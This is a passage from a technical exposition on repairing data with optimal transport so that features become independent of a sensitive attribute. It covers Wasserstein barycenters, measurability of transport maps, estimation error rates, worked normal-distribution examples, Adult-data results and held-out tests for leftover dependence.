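However, relabeling the values of Z one-to-one doesn't change the problem. Income and its logarithm split the population in the same way, so they give the same conditional laws, and X̃ is independent of one exactly when it is independent of the other. The barycenter therefore doesn't depend on the scale of Z, although it does depend on the scale of the features.

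Trésor and Lukashchuk give isolated events a definite conditional law by adding a measure of distance to the model. In their simulations of an orientation sensor, an analyst's 90% intervals had the right coverage when the analyst's notion of distance matched the measuring instrument's, and could have the wrong coverage when it didn't. The choice of distance therefore matters to someone who must draw a conclusion from one observed event. A repair doesn't need this choice, because independence involves only sets of z with positive probability.

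### One function of x and z

For almost every z, Brenier's theorem gives an optimal map T_z from μ_z to the common law ν, provided μ_z has a density. These maps are enough to repair the data when Z takes only a few values, but when Z is continuous, the function T(x, z) = T_z(x) must also be jointly measurable in x and z. Otherwise X̃ = T(X, Z) may not be a random variable, and P(X̃ ∈ A) may be undefined.

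Choosing each map separately doesn't ensure this. Let X and Z be independent and uniform on [0, 1], so that no repair is necessary and each optimal map is T_z(x) = x. Brenier's theorem determines T_z only up to a set of x with probability zero, so we can change it at one point. For each z, we can pick a point g(z) and set T_z(g(z)) = 2, and every T_z is still optimal. The event X̃ = 2 is now the event X = g(Z). Using the axiom of choice, we can construct g so that its graph meets every closed set of positive area in the unit square. The graph then has no well-defined area, so the event X̃ = 2 has no probability.

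Such a function would not arise in a program by accident, and explicit formulas avoid the problem. With a single continuous feature, the rank map is T(x, z) = G⁻¹(F_z(x)). By the disintegration theorem, F_z(x) is measurable in z for each fixed x, and as a distribution function it is right-continuous in x. It is therefore a limit of jointly measurable functions that are constant in x on short intervals, so it is jointly measurable, and so is T. The affine maps for several features are also jointly measurable, because their formulas depend continuously on the means and covariances, which are measurable in z.

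Transport maps for several features generally have no formula, so their joint measurability must be proved. A measurable selection theorem in Cédric Villani's textbook *Optimal Transport: Old and New* shows that if the source and target laws vary measurably with a parameter, one can choose an optimal plan for each parameter value so that the plans also vary measurably. The theorem is about plans, so it does not directly provide the maps that repair needs.

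Xu and Strohmer get from plans to maps by applying disintegration a second time, in the proof of their Lemma 3.1. The lemma is about predictions, but the argument carries over to features:

1. For each z, take the optimal plan π_z between μ_z and ν.
2. Combine the plans, weighted by λ, into one joint distribution of Z, the old value and the new value.
3. Disintegrate this distribution to get the conditional law of the new value, given the old value x and z. This law is measurable in x and z jointly.
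4. By Brenier's theorem, the conditional law puts all its mass on the single point T_z(x) for almost every pair (x, z). Define T(x, z) as that point.

The location of a point mass is a measurable function of the point mass, so T is jointly measurable. The weighted combination in step 2 is well defined only if the plans in step 1 vary measurably with z. Xu and Strohmer assume this without proof, and Villani's selection result justifies the assumption.

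When μ_z has ties and the optimal plan isn't a map, the conditional law in step 3 is spread over several points, and the repair draws the new value at random from that law.

In *Measurability of optimal transportation and strong coupling of martingale measures*, Fontbona, Guérin and Méléard (2008) prove the result for maps directly. They assume that, for almost every z, μ_z puts no mass on sets of dimension d − 1 or lower and the optimal plan is unique and given by a map. They first show that the support of the optimal plan, roughly the set of pairs of points between which it moves mass, varies measurably with z. Then they divide the target space into cubes of side length 2^(−k) and send each pair (x, z) to the center of the cube that contains T_z(x). Each approximate map is jointly measurable. Refining the grid moves the values by at most a fixed multiple of 2^(−k), so the approximations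 converge, and their limit agrees with T_z for almost every z.

Fontbona and colleagues point out that earlier measurability results either dealt with transport plans or needed a topology on the parameter (a notion of which values are close together). Their result needs no topology, so Z can be any combination of age, sex and race.

### The barycenter of a continuum

The definition of the barycenter extends from a few groups to a continuum by replacing the weighted sum with an integral. It is the distribution ν that minimizes

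∫ W2(μ_z, ν)² dλ(z).

*Existence and Consistency of Wasserstein Barycenters* (Le Gouic and Loubes, 2015) proves that a minimizer exists under two conditions. The first is that the integral is finite for at least one ν. Otherwise it is infinite for every ν, and there is nothing to minimize. *Bayesian Learning with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2018) gives an equivalent condition that is easier to check, which here is that the features have a finite mean squared length, E‖X‖² < ∞. To see the equivalence, take ν to be a point mass at 0. The squared Wasserstein distance from μ_z to ν is then the average of ‖X‖² given Z = z, and integrating over z gives E‖X‖².

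The mean squared length of μ_z must have a finite average over z, and it isn't enough for it to be finite at each z. Suppose Z is uniform between 0 and 1, and X given z is normal with mean 1/z and standard deviation 1. Each μ_z has a finite mean squared length, but the average of 1/z² is infinite, so no common law has a finite cost. Xu and Strohmer argue that the condition always holds in practice because a training set contains finitely many values of z. That guarantees a barycenter for each training set, but in this example its mean would be the average of 1/z over the sample, which grows without limit as the sample gets larger.

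The second condition is that the space of feature values must be separable, locally compact and geodesic. Together, local compactness and the geodesic property make closed balls compact, which prevents a sequence of ever better candidates from losing mass to infinity. In a geodesic space, every two points have a midpoint. The integers have no point halfway between 0 and 1, which is why a barycenter of counts may need fractional values. Ordinary d-dimensional space has all three properties. *On the geometry of Wasserstein barycenter I* (2024) describes the existence theorem with these conditions as apparently the best published, and extends it to some infinite-dimensional spaces.

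The proof approximates the continuum by finite families of laws, which have barycenters by Agueh and Carlier's theorem. Le Gouic and Loubes then show that as the approximations improve, a subsequence of these barycenters converges to a barycenter of the continuum. If the continuum has only one barycenter, the whole sequence converges to it. This supports the common practice of dividing age into narrow bands to compute the target, because the bands' barycenter approaches the continuum's as the bands get narrower.

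Uniqueness requires a set of values z, with positive probability, for which the law μ_z puts no mass on sets of dimension d − 1 or lower. With finitely many groups, one such group was enough, but a single value of a continuous Z has no weight in the integral.

To see why this condition makes the barycenter unique, suppose ν₀ and ν₁ were two different barycenters, and consider their equal mixture. We can move μ_z onto the mixture by sending half the mass at each point along the optimal plan to ν₀ and the other half along the optimal plan to ν₁. The cost of this combined plan is the average of the two separate costs. If μ_z satisfies the condition, the combined plan can't be optimal, because it splits the mass at some points and Brenier's theorem says that the optimal plan is a map. The optimal cost of reaching the mixture is therefore strictly below the average for a positive share of z and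 no higher than the average for the rest. This gives the mixture a lower total cost than either barycenter, which contradicts the fact that barycenters minimize the total cost.

The barycenter is unique if a positive share of the laws are suitable, but an optimal map is guaranteed only for values of z whose own law is suitable. For example, if the feature is wages and everyone above a certain age has retired and earns nothing, the barycenter can still be unique, but the repair has to draw the retired people's new values at random.

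### An example with normal distributions

Let Z be uniform on [0, 1]. For instance, Z could be a person's rank by age, with 0 for the youngest and 1 for the oldest. Suppose that X given Z = z is normal with mean 10z and standard deviation 1 + z, so older people's values of X are higher on average and vary more. The mean of X² is 107/3, which is finite, and every conditional law has a density, so there is exactly one barycenter.

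With a single feature, the barycenter's value at each rank u is the average of the values at that rank over all z. Let Φ⁻¹(u) be the value at rank u in the standard normal distribution. Then

∫₀¹ [10z + (1 + z) Φ⁻¹(u)] dz = 5 + 1.5 Φ⁻¹(u).

This is the quantile function of a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1.5, so the barycenter is N(5, 1.5²). The map standardizes each value with the mean and standard deviation for its own z, then converts it to the common scale:

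T(x, z) = 5 + 1.5 (x − 10z)/(1 + z).

For a record with z = 0.2 and x = 4, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.2. The new value is 5 + 1.5 × 2/1.2 = 7.5. The same original value of 4 leads to very different results at other ages:

| z | Mean of X | Standard deviation of X | New value for x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 | 7.5 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
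| 0.8 | 8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

A value of 4 is extremely high for the youngest person and very low for the oldest. The transport map leaves every value unchanged at z = 0.5, because the conditional distribution there is already the barycenter.

The repaired value has the distribution N(5, 1.5²) for every z, so it is independent of Z. T is continuous in x and z, so it is jointly measurable and the guarantee also holds at each individual value of z.

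To find the average movement, write X = 10z + (1 + z)U, where U is standard normal. The repaired value is 5 + 1.5U, and it differs from X by (5 − 10z) + (0.5 − z)U. The mean square of this difference for a given z is

(5 − 10z)² + (0.5 − z)² = 101 (z − 0.5)².

The average of (z − 0.5)² over the interval is 1/12, so the mean squared movement is 101/12, or about 8.4. A typical record moves by about 2.9.

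Matching the means accounts for 100/12 of the 101/12 in squared movement, and matching the standard deviations accounts for the other 1/12, about 1% of the total. Subtracting only the effect of age on the mean, as a regression would, gives X − 10Z + 5, which has zero correlation with Z but isn't independent of it. If a lender approved everyone above 7 on this feature, the approval rate would be 2.3% at z = 0 and 15.9% at z = 1. Matching the standard deviations as well removes this gap.

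The law of Z affects the target distribution but not whether the repaired feature is independent of Z. In a younger population where Z averages 0.3, the barycenter would be N(3, 1.3²). If the conditional laws μ_z are the same there, the old maps still send each of them to N(5, 1.5²). The repaired feature is therefore still independent of Z, although the old maps move the records further than necessary.

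The formulas for several features extend in the same way, with integrals in place of sums. Suppose two features each have a standard normal distribution at every z and are jointly normal, with a correlation of 2z − 1 that rises from −1 to 1. Column-wise repair would again change nothing. The variance is 2z along the diagonal x₁ = x₂ and 2(1 − z) along the other diagonal. Since these axes are the same for all z, the barycenter's standard deviation along each is the average of the standard deviations:

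∫₀¹ √(2z) dz = 2√2/3.

The barycenter is a normal distribution with variance 8/9 in every direction. The map multiplies the coordinate along the line x₁ = x₂ by 2/(3√z) and the other coordinate by 2/(3√(1 − z)). The mean squared movement is 2/9.

There is no optimal map at z = 0 or z = 1. The features are perfectly correlated there, so all the mass lies on a line, and the optimal plan must split each point to fill the round cloud. These two values have probability zero, so the repaired features are still independent of Z. Near them, however, the map is very sensitive to measurement error. At z = 0.01, it stretches one direction by a factor of 6.7, along with any error in that direction.

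## Estimating the maps from samples of a few groups

An analyst usually knows the groups' distributions only through samples. A sample's distribution consists of separate points, so Brenier's theorem doesn't apply. If two samples are the same size, an optimal map still exists, because some one-to-one matching of their records is always an optimal plan. If the sizes differ, there is still an optimal plan but generally no map. A map can merge points but can't split them, so it can carry one sample of distinct points onto another only if the size of the first is a multiple of the size of the second.

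Suppose group 0 has records at 0 and 6, and group 1 has records at 3, 6 and 12. Each record in group 0 carries half of its group's mass, and each record in group 1 a third. A map from group 0 reaches at most two of the three points in group 1. A map in the other direction fails too, because no number of thirds adds up to a half. The optimal plan keeps the sorted order and splits the mass. Weighted by the groups' shares of the five records, 2/5 and 3/5, the matched records meet at these points:

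| From group 0 | From group 1 | Mass | Meeting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1/3 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 6 | 1/6 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 6 | 1/6 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 1/3 | 9.6 |

The four meeting points, with their masses, form the barycenter. Del Barrio and colleagues describe two ways to turn such a plan into a repaired table.

Procedure A gives each record a single new value, the average of its meeting points. The record at 0 sends two thirds of its mass to 1.8 and one third to 3.6, so it becomes 2.4. Group 0 ends up as {2.4, 8.4} and group 1 as {1.8, 4.8, 9.6}. Both groups now have a mean of 5.4, but their variances are 9 and 10.3. They also have no value in common, so anyone who knows the two lists can tell a person's group from the repaired value.

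Procedure B splits each record into weighted copies, one for each of its meeting points. Both groups then have the values 1.8, 3.6, 6 and 9.6, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so their distributions are identical. Each group needs one row per nonzero entry of the plan. For samples of n₀ and n₁ records, some optimal plan always has at most n₀ + n₁ − 1 such entries, so the table can be kept to less than twice its original length. An analyst could keep one row per person by drawing one of the copies at random, but then the groups match only on average over the draws.

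### The test on the Adult data

Del Barrio and colleagues used procedure B to get the figures given earlier for their experiment on the Adult data, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They also tried procedure A and column-wise repair. They trained the two models on 27,325 of the 29,825 records and repaired only the remaining 2,500. The table gives the error rates and disparate impact ratios, with 95% confidence intervals.

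| Model | Repair | Error | Ratio | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 20.6% | 0.50 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| | A | 21.8% | 0.94 | 0.84 to 1.03 |
| | B | 20.8% | 1 | 0.91 to 1.10 |
| | Column-wise | 21.3% | 0.94 | 0.84 to 1.04 |
| Random forest | None | 16.8% | 0.48 | 0.43 to 0.54 |
| | A | 22.7% | 1.10 | 0.98 to 1.22 |
| | B | 20.5% | 1 | 0.89 to 1.11 |
| | Column-wise | 21.5% | 1.09 | 0.98 to 1.20 |

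B had the lowest error after repair with both models. With logistic regression, it added about 3 errors among the 2,500 records, while A added 29. This is a little surprising, because A moves records less on average. A record's squared distance to the average of several points is never larger than its average squared distance to those points.

The ratios are much less informative. All the intervals after repair contain 1, so the test doesn't show that A or column-wise repair left any disparity. B's ratio is exactly 1 by construction. Del Barrio and colleagues fitted the plan to the same 2,500 records on which they measured the ratio, and B gives the two sexes identical weighted lists of values in those records, so every classifier approves the same share of each sex. The ratio would have been 1 in any other sample they repaired this way, so the interval around it doesn't measure how much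 the ratio varies or show how the maps would treat the next 2,500 people.

### Independence in the sample and in the population

Let μ_z be the true distribution of group z, μ̂_z the distribution of the sample from that group, and T̂_z the estimated map. The repair achieves sample independence if T̂_z pushes μ̂_z onto the same distribution for every z, and population independence if T̂_z pushes μ_z onto the same distribution for every z. Procedure B guarantees sample independence, which is enough for computing approval rates within the published table, but someone who trains a model on the table and applies it to new applicants needs population independence.

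Suppose an analyst estimates a group's rank map for a single feature from n records, and a lender approves everyone above the median of the common distribution. For this group, the lender's cutoff is the median of the n records. Half of the sample lies above it, but the share of the whole group above it varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n, whatever the distribution of the feature. That is 0.8 percentage points for 4,000 records and 8 points for 40. A group with 40 records in the sample could easily have an approval rate of 42% or 58% among new applicants, compared with about 50% for a large group.

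Stricter cutoffs make the ratio less stable. If the lender approves the top 20%, the standard deviation for 40 records is √(0.2 × 0.8/40), or 6.3 percentage points. The disparate impact ratio among new applicants would typically differ from 1 by about 0.3, although it is 1 in the sample.

### How map error becomes leftover dependence

For any number of features, a short argument connects the error of an estimated map to the dependence it leaves behind. Let T_z be the true map from μ_z to the common law ν, and let X have the law μ_z. Consider the pair

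(T̂_z(X), T_z(X)).

Its first entry has the law that the estimated map produces, and its second entry has the law ν. The pair is therefore a transport plan between those two laws, and its cost is E‖T̂_z(X) − T_z(X)‖². Since the squared Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan,

W2(law of T̂_z(X), ν) ≤ √(E‖T̂_z(X) − T_z(X)‖²).

The right side is the root mean squared error of the map. By the triangle inequality, the transformed laws of two groups differ in W2 by at most the sum of the two groups' errors. This bound can be far larger than the actual distance, since an estimated map that differs greatly from T_z may still produce exactly ν.

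Fukuchi (2025), in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, uses a bound of this kind for predictions, starting from a squared error averaged over the groups. Such an average can hide a large error in a small group. If a group makes up 5% of the population and the overall root mean squared error is 0.1, the group's own error can be as large as 0.1/√0.05, or 0.45. In general, one has to divide the overall error by √w, where w is the smallest group's weight. Fukuchi divides by √(Mw) for M groups, which makes the bound too small when there are many groups. Suppose ten equally weighted groups have the same law, and the estimated maps shift one of them by +9 and the others by −1. The overall error is 3, and Fukuchi's bound on the distance from the groups to a suitable common law is also 3. But the shifted laws are 10 apart, so any common law is at least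 5 away from one of them.

Two distributions can be close in W2 distance and still have a large total variation distance. With large samples, A's two lists of values are nearly the same in W2, yet they may have no value in common. A small W2 distance does limit the effect on smooth scores. If a score changes by at most K per unit of distance, the groups' average scores differ by at most K times the W2 distance between their repaired laws, but this bound does not cover decisions with a sharp cutoff.

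### How fast the error falls

The simplest estimate uses the sample as it is. Its quality depends on the distance W2(μ̂_z, μ_z) between the sample and the population, which shrinks slowly when there are many features. In d dimensions, it takes on the order of r^(−d) sampled records for nearly every possible new record to be within distance r of one of them. With n records, the gaps are therefore about n^(−1/d) wide, and W2 can't shrink faster than that. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing*, quote a bound by Fournier and Guillin that matches this rate for more than four features, provided extreme values are rare enough. For fewer than four features, the bound gives a worst-case rate of n^(−1/4).

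Smooth maps are easier to estimate, because nearby records then carry information about each other. Hütter and Rigollet (2019), in *Minimax estimation of smooth optimal transport maps*, found the first minimax rates in general dimension, meaning the best error that any estimator can guarantee in the worst case. Their estimator builds the convex function behind the map from a limited number of wavelets (small localized waves), and it nearly attains the optimal rate. For a map with α bounded derivatives, the root mean squared error falls like

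n^(−α/(2α − 2 + d)),

up to logarithmic factors, but never faster than n^(−1/2). With α = 1, this is the raw rate of n^(−1/d). The table shows how many times more records one needs to cut the error in half.

| Features | Raw sample | Two derivatives | Four derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 11 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 64 | 16 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 2,048 | 91 |

The theory behind the faster rates assumes continuous features with well-behaved densities. That excludes counts and features like capital gain in the Adult data, which is zero for most people.

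A common way to prove that no estimator can beat a given error rate is to construct many transport maps that are far from each other but produce samples that are almost impossible to tell apart. Any estimator must then confuse some of these maps and make a large error. *Minimax Rates of Estimation for Optimal Transport Map between Infinite-Dimensional Spaces* (2025) applies this method to features that are whole curves instead of lists of numbers.

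Entropic estimators add a penalty to the transport cost, equal to ε times the relative entropy between the plan and a completely random pairing. The penalty spreads each record's mass over many destinations. For a fixed ε, the sampling error falls like n^(−1/2) in any number of features, although the constant grows quickly as ε shrinks. However, the estimator converges to a blurred plan. If the analyst turns this plan into a map by averaging each record's destinations, as in procedure A, some dependence on the sensitive attribute remains however large the sample is.

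For example, take two groups of equal size with normal distributions, mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 2. The barycenter has a standard deviation of 1.5. With ε = 1 and unlimited data, the averaged maps produce standard deviations of 1.27 and 1.38. A lender who approves everyone above 2 would accept 5.8% of one group and 7.4% of the other, a ratio of 0.78. Drawing each destination at random from the blurred plan avoids this bias, because the destinations still have distribution ν, but it adds noise to the records. Letting ε shrink as the sample grows also removes the bias, but the convergence rate then depends on the number of features again.

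Some blurring may still be worthwhile in small samples. In *Fairness with Continuous Optimal Transport*, Chiappa and Pacchiano (2021) used a smoothed transport distance to adjust a classifier's parameters and bring the groups' scores closer together. They report that this worked better than discrete transport when data was scarce, and about equally well otherwise. But their scores are one-dimensional, so the comparison is weak evidence about maps for many features.

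The barycenter is itself an estimate, but errors in it only add movement. To bound the extra movement, write V(ν) for the root mean squared distance that records move when the common law is ν, and V̂(ν) for the same quantity computed with the samples. Let δ be the root mean square, over the groups, of W2(μ̂_z, μ_z). By the triangle inequality, V and V̂ never differ by more than δ. If ν̂ is the barycenter of the samples and ν̄ the true one, then

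V(ν̂) ≤ V̂(ν̂) + δ ≤ V̂(ν̄) + δ ≤ V(ν̄) + 2δ.

The middle step holds because ν̂ minimizes V̂. The extra movement therefore shrinks at least as fast as the distance between the samples and the population, which shrinks like n^(−1/d) in high dimension. This doesn't bound the distance from ν̂ to ν̄, which is harder to do, but repair doesn't require that bound.

### What the rates mean for a small group

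The n in these rates is the number of records in one group, not in the whole data set. If a sample of 10,000 people contains 200 members of a minority, the minority's map has to be estimated from those 200 records. With five features and the raw rate, its error is about 2.2 times the majority's. Halving the minority's error would take 32 times as many minority records, or 6,400, which requires a sample of 320,000 at the same population share.

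Leaving the minority unchanged and moving the majority onto the minority's distribution doesn't avoid the problem. The analyst knows that distribution only from the same 200 records, so the map would move the majority onto an inaccurate estimate of it.

A simpler map is often better for such a group. Affine maps for five features need only 20 numbers per group, and their sampling error falls like n^(−1/2). With 200 records, the error in each mean is about 7% of a standard deviation. More data doesn't remove the dependence that affine maps leave, but with 200 records that dependence may be smaller than the sampling error of a flexible map. An analyst can find out which error is larger by testing both repairs on records held out from fitting.

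### Extending the maps to new records

Procedures A and B define new values only for the records in the sample. A new applicant will usually have feature values that nobody in the sample has, so the analyst must extend the maps.

Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, consider an organization with a small set of "research" records and a much larger archive. They fit the repair on the research records and apply it to the archive, treating each feature separately:

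1. Lay a grid of equally spaced values over the range of the research data.
2. Estimate each group's distribution on the grid by replacing every record with a small bell curve and adding up the curves.
3. Compute the barycenter on the same grid, and an optimal plan from each group to it.
4. For a new record between two grid values, pick one of the two at random, with the nearer one more likely.
5. Draw the record's new value from the destinations that the plan assigns to that grid value.

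They required independence within each level of education rather than overall. They measured leftover dependence with a symmetrized relative entropy, which is zero under independence. In a simulation repeated 200 times, they used 500 research records and 5,000 archive records. For the Adult data, with sex as Z, they used 10,000 research records and 35,222 archive records.

| Data | Feature | Research: before | Research: after | Archive: before | Archive: after |
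|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | First | 7.49 | 0.09 | 6.28 | 0.39 |
| Simulated | Second | 7.27 | 0.09 | 6.38 | 0.44 |
| Adult | Age | 1.11 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Adult | Hours worked | 2.70 | 0.53 | 1.31 | 0.37 |

In every row, a larger share of the dependence remained in the archive than in the research data. In the simulation, the share was about 1% in the research data and 6% to 7% in the archive. For age in the Adult data, the shares were 31% and 57%, so the repair removed less than half of the dependence on sex from the records that weren't used to estimate it.

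The absolute numbers are hard to interpret. The simulated groups are normal with variance 1 and means one unit apart, so the stated measure should equal 0.5, but the reported values are 6 or 7. Some of the gap between the two unrepaired parts of the Adult data, which Langbridge and colleagues attribute to drift, may come from how they estimate the measure. In the simulation, the smaller part also scores higher before repair, even though both parts have the same distribution.

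They also ran procedure A on the research records. It had done better than their method in the simulation, with a leftover of 0.007, but here it only reduced the dependence of hours worked from 2.70 to 2.13. This may be because so many people work exactly 40 hours, and A moves the men's and the women's spikes to slightly different places, which a shared grid prevents.

De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025), in *A Proposal of Smooth Interpolation to Optimal Transport for Restoring Biased Data*, extend the maps for all features jointly. Let x₁, …, x_n be the records of one group and x̃₁, …, x̃_n their repaired values. The method picks numbers ψ₁, …, ψ_n and defines the convex function

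φ(x) = max over j of (x · x̃_j − ψ_j).

A new record x gets the value x̃_j for whichever j attains the maximum. This rule is the gradient of a convex function, as an optimal map should be. With the right ψ's, each sampled record keeps its own repaired value. The rule jumps at the boundaries between regions, so a further step replaces φ(x) by

min over y of [ φ(y) + ‖y − x‖²/(2ε) ],

whose gradient is continuous. A linear program finds the ψ's that allow the largest ε and hence the smoothest map.

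The formula for ε comes from work where the destinations lie within distance 1 of the origin, and it can fail on other scales. For two records at 0 and 10 that should keep their values, it gives ε = 25, and the smoothed map sends 10 to 0.2. Dividing the repaired values by 10 first and multiplying the result by 10 afterwards fixes this.

The interpolation saves computing time when new records keep arriving. Solving the transport problem again for n old and m new records takes time proportional to (n + m)³, whereas the interpolation needs one calculation of order n^2.5, up to a logarithmic factor, and then a small optimization for each new record. There is less evidence that it removes dependence. De-Diego and colleagues fitted the maps on 200 simulated records per group with three features, applied them to 40 new ones per group, and judged the result from a plot. In another simulation, with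 ten-fold cross-validation, they repaired only one of five features.

For large samples they suggest skipping the smoothing, so that every new record receives a repaired value from its own group's list. If procedure A produced the lists, the lists may have no value in common, and the exact digits would then reveal every new applicant's group. Procedure B, with a random draw among the copies, avoids this because both groups share one list.

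Kernel regression is simpler. Li and colleagues give a new record the weighted average of the repaired values of the sampled records in its group. The weights fall with distance at a rate set by a bandwidth h. They apply the method to a model's outputs, but it works the same way for features. With n records per group, their bound on the squared W2 distance between two groups has one term proportional to n² e^(−1/h²) and another proportional to W2(μ̂_z, μ_z)²/h⁴. A smaller h reduces the first term but increases the second. With 10,000 records, the factor n² e^(−1/h²) drops below 1 only if h is less than 0.23, where 1/h⁴ is already about 340. The bound is therefore useful only for very large samples. Li and colleagues list the lack of a convergence analysis as a limitation.

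Their experiments were more encouraging. They repaired image representations with 128 and 512 features, using race or a combination of sex and age as Z. In two-dimensional plots, the groups remained clearly separated after column-wise repair but mixed well after joint repair. Joint repair also gave a better trade-off between accuracy and parity. At the raw rate, halving the error with 512 features would take 2⁵¹² times as many records, so if the repair works for new images, the representations must effectively vary in far fewer than 512 directions. The plots don't establish that it works, because a classifier may find differences that aren't visible in two dimensions.

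### Guarantees for one-dimensional predictions

Repairing a model's predictions instead of its inputs avoids the problem of dimension, because a prediction such as a salary is a single number no matter how many features the model uses. The steps listed in *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024), from learning the groups' distributions of predictions to computing the transport maps, all involve only one-dimensional distributions.

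This lets the analyst guarantee approximate parity without assuming anything about the shape of the distributions. Suppose the analyst trains a model on some records and estimates the rank maps from n_z other records in each group z. Suppose also that the predictions have no ties. Let F_z be the true distribution function of the predictions in group z, and F̂_z its estimate.

1. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, F̂_z differs from F_z by at most 1.36/√n_z at every point, with probability at least 95%.
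2. A repaired prediction lies above a given cutoff exactly when F̂_z(x) is above some rank v, and v is the same for all groups.
3. The true ranks F_z(X) are uniform, so the approved share of group z is within 1.36/√n_z of 1 − v.
4. At every cutoff, the approval rates of two groups therefore differ by at most 1.36/√n₀ + 1.36/√n₁, with probability at least 90%.

The difference is at most 9 percentage points with 4,000 records in one group and 400 in the other, and at most 24 points with 4,000 and 40. These bounds do not depend on the quality of the model or on error in the common law. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* gives a distribution-free guarantee of this type and, under stronger assumptions, a bound on accuracy.

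Fukuchi's 2025 result concerns accuracy. It asks how close a method can get to the best fair prediction if it must reach parity as the sample grows. The method trains an ordinary predictor on half of the data and fits the maps on the other half. Its worst-case mean squared distance from the best fair prediction is at most a constant times

L² Σ w_z R_z + (ñ / ln ñ)^(−α/(α+β)).

Here R_z is the smallest worst-case error of ordinary regression in group z, and w_z is the group's weight. The slopes of the true maps must lie between 1/L and L. The exponent describes how hard the maps are to estimate. A larger α means simple maps approximate the true ones better, and a larger β means a good approximation needs more parameters. For maps with γ derivatives, α = 2γ and β = 1. Fukuchi also shows that no method satisfying the parity requirement can have a smaller error than ordinary regression.

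When ordinary prediction is harder than estimating the maps, learning to predict fairly is about as hard as learning to predict. Suppose that the regression function and the maps both have two derivatives, and that the regression function depends on five variables. The regression term then falls like n^(−4/9) and the map term like n^(−4/5). With 10,000 records, ignoring constants and logarithms, these are about 0.017 and 0.0006. (Fukuchi prints n^(−2/9) for the regression term, the rate before squaring.) According to Fukuchi, the earlier bound in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* could never fall faster than n^(−1/2), and it required the density of the predictions to stay between two positive limits. The new theorem replaces that condition with a weaker one. However, the method may be hard to compute, because it optimizes over maps that must fit together exactly into a barycenter.

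The effective sample size ñ is the smallest value of n_z/w_z over the groups. In the sample with 200 minority members among 10,000 people, weighting by population share gives ñ = 10,000, the full sample size, while equal weights give ñ = 400. The minority's map is equally inaccurate under either weighting, but its errors count for little when weighted by population share.

### Testing for leftover dependence on held-out data

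Whatever method an analyst uses, the way to check population independence is to test the maps on people who played no part in fitting them. With a few groups, the procedure is straightforward:

1. Fit the common law and the maps on one part of the data.
2. Apply them, without refitting, to the rest.
3. Train classifiers to predict Z from half of these newly repaired records.
4. Measure the classifiers' balanced error on the other half.

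Skipping the split makes the measured error meaningless. On the records used for fitting, every classifier has a balanced error of exactly 50% after procedure B, even if the maps would fail for new people. After procedure A, a classifier that memorizes the values can have an error of zero, even if the two distributions are nearly the same.

By del Barrio and colleagues' formula for the lowest possible balanced error, each classifier gives a lower bound on the total variation distance between the groups:

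total variation distance ≥ 1 − 2 × balanced error.

Suppose a classifier has a balanced error of 44% on 500 test records from each group. The standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the gap from 50% is unlikely to be due to chance. The estimated lower bound on the total variation distance is 0.12, and the distance is at least 0.07 with 95% confidence. An error close to 50% proves much less, because a different classifier might do better. It therefore makes sense to try several kinds, including one that can pick up exact values, such as a deep decision tree.

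The test also needs enough members of the smallest group. In the earlier example with an approval rate of 30%, guaranteeing a disparate impact ratio of 0.8 required a balanced error of at least 46.25%. Even with the best possible classifier and unlimited majority records, the final test half alone would need about 275 minority records to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this error from 50% at the usual 5% level. With 40 minority records, the test would usually miss the difference.

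If the analyst already knows which decision the data will serve, measuring approval rates directly is easier. The disparate impact ratio on held-out records, with its confidence interval, is a narrower check than the classifier test, but it doesn't depend on finding a good classifier for Z. An agency that releases data for unknown uses can't run this check because it doesn't know which decision to test.

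## Estimating the maps when the attribute is continuous

Suppose a lender wants to remove exact date of birth from a single feature, and no two people in the sample share a date. Each value of Z then has one record, so the sample's version of μ_z is a point mass at that person's feature value xᵢ. The average squared distance from these n point masses to a candidate common law ν is

(1/n) Σ ∫ (xᵢ − y)² dν(y) = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² + ∫ (y − x̄)² dν(y),

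where x̄ is the overall mean. The last term is zero only if ν puts all its mass at x̄. The barycenter is therefore the single point x̄, and everyone receives the same value. The repaired feature is perfectly independent of age and contains no information.

Choosing a different common distribution ν doesn't help. Each person is the only member of their group, so the rule for repeated values draws their rank at random between 0 and 1. Their new value is then a random draw from ν, independent of the old one.

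The true barycenter is a single point if Z explains all the variability in X, as Lipnick, Tabak and colleagues (2025) note in *The Monge optimal transport barycenter problem*. But with only one record per value of Z, the sample doesn't show whether Z determines X or is unrelated to it.

Small groups cause a milder version of the same collapse. Suppose a feature is normally distributed and already independent of Z, so an ideal repair would leave it unchanged. Matching ranks within groups of k records replaces each value with the average, across all groups, of the values at that rank. With many groups, the repaired feature keeps 0% of the original variance for k = 1, 32% for k = 2, 64% for k = 5 and 79% for k = 10.

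### Borrowing from nearby values

To avoid the collapse, an estimator has to use records with nearby values of z, which makes sense only if the conditional laws change gradually. Tabak and colleagues assume that the conditional density is smooth in z. Another version of the assumption is

W2(μ_z, μ_z′) ≤ L |z − z′|

for some constant L. If X = 10Z + noise, and the noise has the same distribution at every z, then L = 10. The assumption fails where the law jumps. Hours worked, for instance, may drop sharply at retirement age. An analyst who knows where the jump is can avoid pooling records across it.

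If we pool all the records in a window of width h, the law of the pooled records is within W2 distance Lh of μ_z for every z in the window. To show this, we can split μ_z into scaled copies of itself, one for each attribute value in the pool and in the same proportions, and move each copy optimally onto the law for its value. The root mean squared distance moved is at most Lh for each copy, and therefore overall.

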